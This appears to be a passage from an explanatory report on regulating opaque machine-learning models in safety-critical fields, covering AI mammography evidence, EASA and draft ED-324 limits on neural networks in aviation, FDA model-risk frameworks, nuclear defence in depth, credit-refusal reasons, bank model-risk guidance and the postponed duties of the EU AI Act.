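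| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms, and that radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. That is a drop from about two readings per woman to 1.1.

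The most important result is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, because many of them were missed by screening or grew quickly. There were 12 percent fewer with AI, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval, calculated from these counts, runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did. The trial was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

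If all 76 additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Some of the 76 were probably slower-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those early may still help, though the trial did not measure whether AI saves lives. Others might never have harmed the women, who may then have had unnecessary treatment.

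Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the test scores that hospitals had for the first Epic sepsis model. The researchers compared entire screening procedures, including the radiologists' work, and followed the women long enough to count cancers that screening had missed. The results do not show what would happen if AI read mammograms without radiologists, or how well the software would work with different machines or in another country.

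### When a record is enough

The two cases suggest four conditions under which people can reasonably rely on an opaque model's record. First, they need enough feedback from the setting where the model is used. Weather forecasters get it every day, while the Swedish researchers needed a large trial and two years of follow-up. However long it takes, the feedback has to arrive before people depend on the model in situations where its errors would go unnoticed.

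Second, the task has to stay much the same, or change slowly enough for people to notice. The laws that govern the atmosphere don't change, although a warming climate produces more temperatures outside the old range. Mammograms change when a hospital buys new machines, so the hospital should then check the software again.

Third, people must be able to tolerate individual errors while they collect the model's record. A missed cancer or a wrong hurricane forecast can lead to deaths, but existing methods make these mistakes too, so a model with a lower error rate reduces overall harm. Forecasters issue new forecasts every few hours and can correct an early mistake before the storm arrives.

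Finally, an established method should run alongside the model, so that people can compare results and notice when the model goes wrong. The established method is easy to neglect once the model succeeds. A hospital that trains fewer radiologists because its software reads scans well may later be unable to tell that the software has deteriorated. Weather services that stopped maintaining physics-based models would lose both this check and the starting point for most of their AI forecasts.

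Many high-stakes tasks fail at least one of these conditions.

| Task | Why a record is hard to obtain or rely on |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a glacier's loss of ice by 2100 | Nobody can check the forecast before people act on it |
| Predicting how a severe reactor accident will develop | Such accidents are very rare, and a single error could be catastrophic |
| Deciding whom to detain before trial | Courts never learn what the people they detained would have done |
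| Controlling an airliner in flight | The tolerable failure rate is too low for any practical amount of flying to demonstrate |
| Forecasting the first weeks of a new pandemic | Past outbreaks may differ from the new one in ways that matter |

A model's track record might not be enough to justify detention, even if courts could obtain it. Smart, James and colleagues argue that a reliable process can justify a belief without morally justifying what people do because of it, and that such uses need robust human procedures around the model's output. A defendant can reasonably ask for a reason that applies to their own case, and a success rate across thousands of other people is not such a reason.

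Developers can sometimes create the missing conditions by running a model silently for months and comparing its outputs with what happens, while people continue to make the decisions. This gives them feedback without exposing anyone to the model's errors. It would work in a hospital that sees sepsis every week, but a nuclear plant could operate for its entire working life without a severe accident to test the model on.

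## What aviation regulators allow

No realistic amount of flying can show that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators can't approve critical software on its flight record alone. They examine how developers built and checked it, and demand more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For critical functions, developers must be able to explain why each part of the program is there. Nobody can explain the weights of a neural network this way, and Europe's regulator currently doesn't allow such networks in the most critical functions.

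### Approving conventional software

Engineers begin with a hazard assessment. They list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. For airliners, the classification sets a target for how rare the failure must be and an assurance level for the software involved.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Assurance level |
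|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | One in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury of a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | One in 10 million | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | One in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | One in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | None set | E |

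Engineers check the targets mainly against the known failure rates of hardware. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) explains that they don't put a number on the reliability of the software itself. They assume that rigorous development keeps the risk of a serious mistake low enough. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E.

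At levels A to C, developers must be able to trace the source code to requirements. Suppose a program has to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes:

if height < 500 and gear is up, sound the warning

A reviewer can trace the requirement to this line of code and back. Testers write their tests from the requirement and record which lines the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the programmer has added code that no requirement calls for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: the aircraft low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Only the first should trigger the warning.

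This procedure can expose unwanted behaviour before it causes a failure. At level D, developers only have to test the program against its high-level requirements; they don't have to trace individual lines.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, write many of the standards that aviation regulators accept. In 2019 they formed a joint committee on AI, whose statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examined why existing standards don't work for machine learning. A later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), explains that people write conventional designs for others to read and audit, and can trace the code to the aircraft's requirements. A neural network's detailed design is instead produced by a training procedure, and nobody can trace it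 directly to a requirement.

Suppose a network must find the runway in 99 percent of daylight camera images taken within five kilometres of it. A reviewer can't identify which weights fulfil this requirement or which serve no purpose. The program that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. It is easy to trace, but it would be the same if the network had learned a different task.

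Test coverage also doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. The tests for the runway network could reach full coverage even if none of them included snow.

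The training data also determine some of the behavior that written requirements would otherwise specify. If every runway in the data has fresh white markings, the network may come to depend on them, although no requirement says it should. A reviewer who reads only the requirements will not notice this dependence.

### The caps

EASA has responded by limiting how critical a learned component may be. The limit applies to the whole "machine-learning constituent", EASA's term for the network together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For now, EASA will accept a constituent only if no part of it is at level A or B. Air traffic control uses two other scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), and 1 is the strictest level on both. On these scales, EASA excludes SWAL 1 and 2 and AL 1 to 3.

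SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). The August 2025 draft has a similar cap. It covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only networks whose weights stay fixed in service.

| | Aircraft | Air traffic control, SWAL scale | Air traffic control, AL scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, supervised learning | C or lower | 3 or 4 | 4 or lower |
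| EASA, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, supervised learning | C or lower | 2 to 4 | 3 or lower |

The draft and EASA set the same cap on supervised learning for aircraft. For air traffic control, the draft's cap is AL 3, one level higher than EASA's. AL 3 is the ground counterpart of level C, so the draft treats aircraft and control centres alike, while EASA is stricter on the ground. However, EASA would accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, for the least critical uses, but the draft leaves it out.

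Engineers can often lower the assurance level of one component if an independent one would catch its failures. EASA doesn't allow this inside a machine-learning constituent, so a developer can't put an ordinary filter behind a network to justify giving the network only level D. EASA's wording seems to allow a reduction if the independent backup is outside the constituent, as in runtime assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it more strictly, to mean that a network's level can't be lowered just because the network is part of a larger system.

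On an airliner, the cap excludes neural networks from the flight controls, engine control, automatic landing in fog and the main attitude display, because a failure in any of these could be catastrophic. It would also exclude collision avoidance networks like the ACAS Xu prototype, because developers build collision avoidance on today's airliners to level B, which is above the cap. Developers can still use networks for advice that the crew can check or ignore, such as a suggested radio frequency.

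The cap is much less restrictive for small aircraft. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), software in a light aircraft with one piston engine needs only level C even where its failure would be catastrophic, with a target of one failure per million hours. The same use of a network could therefore be too critical to allow in an airliner but acceptable in a small private aircraft.

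### A camera that finds the runway

EASA illustrates its approach with a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean. A neural network finds the runway and its outline in each image from a forward-facing camera. Ordinary software then tracks the runway from image to image and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. The pilot sees the result on a display and flies the aircraft. The system is only for small aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and clear weather.

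EASA assumes that a failure could be hazardous. On an airliner, that would mean level B, so the system would be rejected. On a light aircraft, level C is enough under the FAA's scale.

Instead of traceability, EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will perform well on new inputs. The developer starts by defining the domain of use, which for the landing aid means setting ranges for quantities such as distance, approach angle, brightness and blur from vibration.

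If the developer chooses ten such quantities and divides each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, far too many to photograph. EASA asks developers to evaluate the network on all pairs of quantities, which here means 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. That is feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is dirty. The ranges also leave out much of what a picture contains, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background.

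The data must also meet written requirements. The developer must record where the data came from, check the labels, and show that the data cover the domain in the right proportions. For safety-related uses, no data point in the test set may also appear in the training data. This rule alone would not prevent leakage. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 1,800 in a one-minute approach, and neighbouring images, which are almost identical, could end up on both sides of the split. Testing on runways that are entirely absent from the training data would be fairer.

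### Bounds on the error in service

One of EASA's most demanding objectives is that the developer provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in development. EASA gives a classical formula:

G < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is the gap between the two error rates, N is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of model is. It can be a million or more for a large network.

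The formula gives 0.83 for a million training images, a d of one million and a δ of 1 percent. A network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on up to 83 percent of images in service, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. The developer would need about 124 billion images, or 130 years of continuous filming at 30 images a second, to bring the gap down to 1 percentage point. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

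A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the bound no longer depends on the network's flexibility. With n independent test images, a standard result limits the gap between the test error and the error in service to √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)], with probability at least 1 − δ. About 23,000 images are enough to limit the gap to 1 percentage point with 99 percent confidence. But the images must be independent and come from the conditions of use, so 23,000 consecutive images from 13 approaches would not be enough.

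Even a good bound of this kind is far from a target such as one failure in 100,000 hours. As EASA notes, it also applies to the average error, so the error could be much higher on some runways. The developer has to show that the tracking software removes most of the network's mistakes before they reach the pilot. That is difficult when the same glare misleads the network in several images in a row.

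The developer must also choose a measure of error that reflects the danger. To compare candidate networks, EASA suggests a score based on the area shared by the network's box around the runway and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to one side scores 1,800/2,200, or 82 percent, and so does one placed 2 pixels too high. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, then at three kilometres the first error is about 10 metres and the second about 2. The score is good enough for choosing a network, but the safety assessment needs errors in metres or degrees.

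### Disturbances, confidence and monitors

EASA asks developers to test a neural network against three kinds of disturbance. First, they retrain it with some data changed or starting from different random weights, to see whether the results stay similar. Second, they add disturbances such as sensor noise to the inputs, throughout the domain of use. Third, they test it with adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and images designed to fool it. EASA considers formal proofs promising for this third kind of test but notes that they are still limited to local evaluations, such as small changes to one image.

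Once in service, the system must report a confidence level for its output. It must also monitor whether its inputs are within the domain, its outputs are within the expected limits, and its confidence is high enough. The landing aid gives an uncertainty with each position and marks outputs that the pilot should not use. It also checks the camera and the images, and signals when the pilot should abandon the landing.

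EASA suggests comparing the landing aid's output with satellite navigation or with the radio beams that guide aircraft to larger airports. Either would be a good independent check, but pilots need the camera most where there are no radio beams. In clear weather by day, the pilot can also see the runway, which makes the landing aid safer to introduce but less useful than it would be in fog.

EASA accepts that a developer may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet all the objectives for learning assurance and explanation. The developer must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

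### Two objectives for surrogate models

On the ground, aircraft makers also use surrogate models of structures and engines. All the learning assurance objectives apply to these models, and EASA adds two more. The developer must establish how accurate the original simulation is, and must identify, document and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate introduces.

Suppose a simulation predicts the stress in a wing to within 3 percent of measurements, and a network reproduces the simulation to within 2 percent. The network could then be off by about 5 percent from the real stress, but a developer who tested it only against the simulation would report an error of 2 percent. EASA calls a surrogate like this "another step away from reality" and warns that it may be inaccurate where the results change abruptly, as they do when a panel buckles.

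The error a surrogate model adds matters less if engineers check the chosen design with the full simulation. If the surrogate's output is the final result, EASA expects it to be as credible as the simulation, or expects the developer to compensate for the difference.

### The position in December 2026

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA can make them binding for a particular project. It did so with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition it wrote after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system. The condition requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

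EASA proposed general rules for AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

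The proposal still includes some form of cap. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes it as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with only a remote human presence or none. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the cap. Comments closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA still listed the paper as "proposed".

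In August 2025, the committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 was aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will go no higher than level C because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

| Document or policy | Status | Limit on criticality |
|---|---|---|
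| EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 | Final guidance since March 2024 | Nothing at level A or B |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, comments closed | An initial limit |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed | No change announced |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Level C |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | In use, case by case | No fixed cap, starting with uses such as level D advice |

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as writing its standards first, while the FAA learns from individual applications. An applicant proposes a system to the FAA, and the two sides use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence it needs. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, did this for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow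 the advice. This choice also avoided the hardest part of the traceability problem, since level D doesn't require developers to trace lines of code. The FAA approved the issue paper.

Like EASA, the FAA is starting with networks that do not learn in service. AVweb reports that the FAA has tested EASA's process on Daedalean's landing aid to see whether the process meets the intent of American certification. The FAA worries that ED-324/ARP6983 focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This is closer to what passengers care about, but developers would still have to estimate the expected error from a limited number of tests.

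### Objections and reasons

Manufacturers complain mainly about cost. If EASA and the FAA demand different evidence, a company has to certify the same network twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear this would make many useful systems uneconomic. Their examples include helicopters that could find casualties in difficult conditions or detect obstacles the crew had not foreseen. In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) of NASA also argues that the lack of suitable assurance methods raises costs and delays adoption, and adds that it can lead to catastrophic failures.

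Another complaint is that EASA tells developers what to show but not how to show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting several of EASA's objectives. The draft standard has not easily settled these matters either, since SAE's first ballot on it drew about 1,800 comments.

EASA says it set its cap because there is little operational experience with its guidance, and because nobody has yet worked out acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives for the most critical uses. The complaint about missing methods therefore supports the cap. If developers don't know how to produce the evidence for a level C landing aid, they are not ready to produce it for flight controls. The cost of certifying twice is a better argument for a common standard than for a higher limit.

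The cap has a drawback if a network could prevent accidents that conventional software can't. A helicopter crew can still use a network to point out obstacles if its failure would be classed as no worse than major. But they can't let it steer around those obstacles if a mistake might crash the helicopter, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the pilot.

EASA says it will reconsider the cap as it gains experience. Experience with systems at levels C and D can show whether the evidence developers submit accurately predicts how their networks behave in service. A network at level A would also need another basis for confidence, such as a proof of the property that matters or an independent backup.

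## What regulators require in medicine, nuclear power and credit

Europe's aviation regulator limits how safety-critical a machine-learned component can be. Regulators in medicine, nuclear power and lending have set no comparable limit, but they restrict opaque models in other ways. Medical regulators want evidence that a model works for a stated use. Nuclear regulators want the plant to stay safe even if the model fails. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the real reasons for the decision, which is difficult if an opaque model made it.

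### Influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took its way of judging models from an engineering standard, V&V 40, which ASME published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, called the context of use. They then rate the model risk, which combines model influence (how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). The higher the risk, the more thoroughly they have to verify and validate the model.

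ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, the FDA applied its main concepts to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The drug company, or sponsor, follows seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
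4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

If the model is inadequate, the sponsor can collect more data, test the model more rigorously or change it. The sponsor can also add other evidence, so that less depends on the model.

One FDA example is a drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The choice would depend on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high.

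The same model could have a much less risky role. Suppose everyone stays in hospital, nurses check each participant every hour, and the model only helps the nurses decide who gets an extra check. Out of 1,000 participants, 20 have the reaction. The model rates 600 participants as low-risk, including 2 of the 20.

| | Choosing who goes home | Suggesting extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Low |
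| Consequence of a wrong choice | Possible death at home | A nurse notices up to an hour later |
| Evidence needed | Proof that reactions are very rare in the low-risk group | Signs that the model ranks participants usefully |
| Is this model good enough? | No | Probably |

The trial is already fair evidence for the extra checks, because 4.5 percent of the high-risk group had the reaction, compared with 0.3 percent of the low-risk group. To justify sending low-risk people home, the sponsor might have to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of them will have the reaction. That would take about 3,000 low-risk participants with no cases, and two of the 600 people this model rated low-risk have already had the reaction.

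In the FDA's other example, a separate check lowers the risk rating. A model uses images to check whether each vial of an injectable drug contains the right amount. A wrong amount could harm patients, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium.

That rating may be too lenient. If 1 percent of vials are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. The sample would reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but the model may be the only protection against occasional underfilling.

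The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. It asks sponsors to describe the model's inputs, structure, data and training, in more detail when the risk is higher. The framework therefore requires validation and documentation, but not interpretability.

At the end of June 2026, the FDA still described the guidance as a draft in *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, although its drug centre had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January, it had published ten broader principles developed with the European Medicines Agency. The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have since left, which has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, the journalist Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* In November, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for "super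 intelligence" a key priority. Under an executive order, American agencies now use that term for AI.

### Device changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a network in a medical device may need the FDA's permission again. Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

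For example, the maker of a network that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it with added images from new scanners. The plan could require the retrained network to find at least 95 percent of bleeds in a separate test set, with no more false alarms than before. If it passes, the maker can release it without a new application; otherwise, the maker has to keep the old version.

The plan restores some control over retraining, but its value depends on the quality of its tests. If the maker tries ten retrained versions on one test set and releases the best, part of the apparent improvement will be due to luck.

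### The evidence behind cleared devices

The FDA has cleared many AI devices with little clinical evidence. Most reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

In 2025 Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56 percent) and stated that no such study had been done for 218. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, and 12 were randomised. An earlier review of 521 devices by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found randomised trials for 22 and no published clinical validation for 226.

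If a device's public summary lists no study, the maker may still have done one. Old scans may be enough to test software that measures the volume of an organ, but they can't show how doctors will respond to a device's output or whether patients will benefit. The Swedish mammography trial is an exception among studies of AI devices because it compared whole screening procedures.

Some medical software is exempt from FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A developer with an interpretable model therefore has a better claim to the exemption. Software that analyses medical images is not eligible. But the limits of the exemption have been hard to enforce. Hospitals used the Epic sepsis model without FDA clearance, even though its details were secret.

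The rules for newer systems are not yet settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI before and after they reach the market. In October, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### Nuclear power: keeping the model away from the shutdown system

Nuclear engineers assume that any component can fail, so they place several independent barriers between a failure and a release of radiation, an approach called defence in depth. American design rules require them to separate the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, from the systems that control it day to day. A fault in the control systems must not stop the protection system from working.

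Keeping the control and protection systems separate matters more than the quality of either one. Suppose a network that controls the flow of cooling water gives a dangerous command in one of every 100 disturbances, and the protection system fails in one of every 10,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together in one disturbance in a million. Now suppose both systems use the same water-level sensor, and a false reading from it makes both fail in one disturbance in 1,000. They then fail together at least a thousand times as often as before, and improving the network would hardly reduce that rate.

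In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging each use by the consequences of a failure and by how much the AI does on its own. They advise designers to start from existing nuclear engineering practice and to design the rest of the system so that the plant remains safe if the AI fails. They also want operators to monitor AI throughout its life and consider how it affects the people who work with it. The effect on staff matters because if they trust the AI's reading and dismiss a conflicting alarm from a separate system, the alarm no longer serves as an independent check on the AI.

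The paper is nonbinding advice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already distinguished four levels of AI use in its 2023 strategic plan, from giving people information to acting without them. In 2024 an NRC contractor reviewed the agency's existing guides and found dozens with possible gaps concerning AI.

Plants have introduced machine learning mainly where a mistake can't directly endanger the reactor.

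| Function | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|
| Sorting staff reports of faults | In use at American plants |
| Searching technical documents | In use, for example at Diablo Canyon in California |
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | In use |
| Helping engineers plan fuel loads | In use at some boiling-water reactors |
| Replacing simulations in safety analyses | Mostly research |
| Shutting the reactor down automatically | Utilities rely on conventional systems |

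A neural network would face the strictest demand for validation in safety analysis. Wu and colleagues explain that the NRC accepts a method called best estimate plus uncertainty. Engineers run a realistic simulation of an accident many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and show that the results stay within the safety limit. They commonly use 59 random runs. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so engineers can be 95 percent confident that the highest result is at or above that percentile.

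Suppose the hottest of the 59 runs puts the fuel cladding at 1,150 °C, 54 degrees below the limit of 1,204 °C. A surrogate network could replace the 59 runs with a million, but if its predictions could be wrong by 60 degrees, the possible error would be larger than the 54-degree margin.

The international Nuclear Energy Agency is testing how well machine-learning models predict the critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a surface effectively. Wu and colleagues report that the first phase of the agency's benchmark drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions. The second phase includes a major task on estimating the models' uncertainty. A regulator would need those estimates before accepting such a model in a safety analysis.

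### Credit: the duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why, or how to find out. The reasons must be specific and the main ones the lender actually used, so it is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the required score.

Regulation B's official commentary describes two ways for a lender that uses a points system to identify its reasons for denying credit. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the scores of applicants who barely passed, or with those of all applicants, and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind.

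| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Share of card limit in use | 28 | 40 | 42 |
| Income | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The applicant lost the most points on card use (12) when compared with applicants who barely passed, and on credit history (20) when compared with all applicants. Either answer is acceptable, so even a readable model doesn't always give a single main reason, though anyone can check the subtraction behind each answer.

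A large neural network has no scorecard points to subtract, so a lender using one usually relies on a post hoc explanation. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that such explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau concluded that lenders may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Regulation B also prohibits lenders from relying on sample reasons that don't reflect the real ones, a practice the bureau later addressed (CFPB, 2023).

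The bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit warning about opaque models but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that gives false reasons still breaks the law, whatever model it uses.

The law does not require lenders to use a readable model, and they have found a compromise in neural networks constrained so that they can produce reasons for their scores. The credit bureau Equifax announced one in 2018. A constraint can ensure, for example, that a late payment never raises a score, so a lender at least knows the direction of its effect.

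The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. An attribution can therefore meet the legal duty without telling the applicant what to change, although Congress wanted the notices to help people improve their credit.

Under Regulation B, a lender that wants its scoring system to use an applicant's age directly must first develop and validate the system by accepted statistical methods, then revalidate it periodically. For other scoring systems, the pressure to validate comes mainly from bank supervisors.

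### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

From 2011, American bank supervisors relied on a letter known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have independent experts challenge their models, check whether the design made sense, monitor performance and compare predictions with outcomes. It also asked them to review each model at least once a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same guidance. It keeps the main checks from SR 11-7 but is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no fixed interval for reviews. Banks can use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided they take extra care, such as limiting its use.

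The supervisors also relaxed what they expect banks to know about a model's design. They accept that studying the theory behind a model may be impractical in some cases, and that a bank might instead measure the model's interpretability or compare it with other models. A bank could therefore validate an opaque model. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

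The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC announced in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers uses including credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of failure rather than with technical sophistication, which is close to the FDA's view of model risk. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Explainability is one factor in rating a use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*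 (2026), but the framework imposes no enforceable requirements.

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September for examiners inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes the same duties on "high-risk" AI systems in many fields. These systems include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

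Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret and properly use its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, when it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The system must be suitably accurate and robust throughout its life. Its design must also let people oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, not relying on it too much, and overriding or stopping it.

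These duties require validation but not a readable model. A developer might satisfy the transparency duty for a large network by providing good instructions, error rates and confidence levels. Standards bodies and courts will have to settle how much more the word "interpret" requires.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

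European borrowers already have some rights under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, in a way the customer can understand, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For an opaque model, this works better than a list of attributions, because the company can find the answer by running the model on the changed data.

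| Regime | Status in late 2026 | Interpretability | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA framework for AI in drug applications | Draft as of June | Not required | Recommended, in proportion to risk |
| FDA rules for AI devices | In force | Not required | Required, but seldom through a trial |
| Joint nuclear principles | Advice since 2024 | Not required | Expected, with protection against failure |
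| US notices of credit refusal | In force; 2022 circular withdrawn | Accurate reasons required | Required if the system scores age |
| US bank model-risk guidance | In force but not enforceable | One option | Expected, mainly at large banks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Users must be able to interpret outputs | Required |

### Whether human review helps

The AI Act relies partly on people to catch a model's mistakes, as do many hospitals and banks. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. He thinks the requirement can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and shifting the blame to the reviewer.

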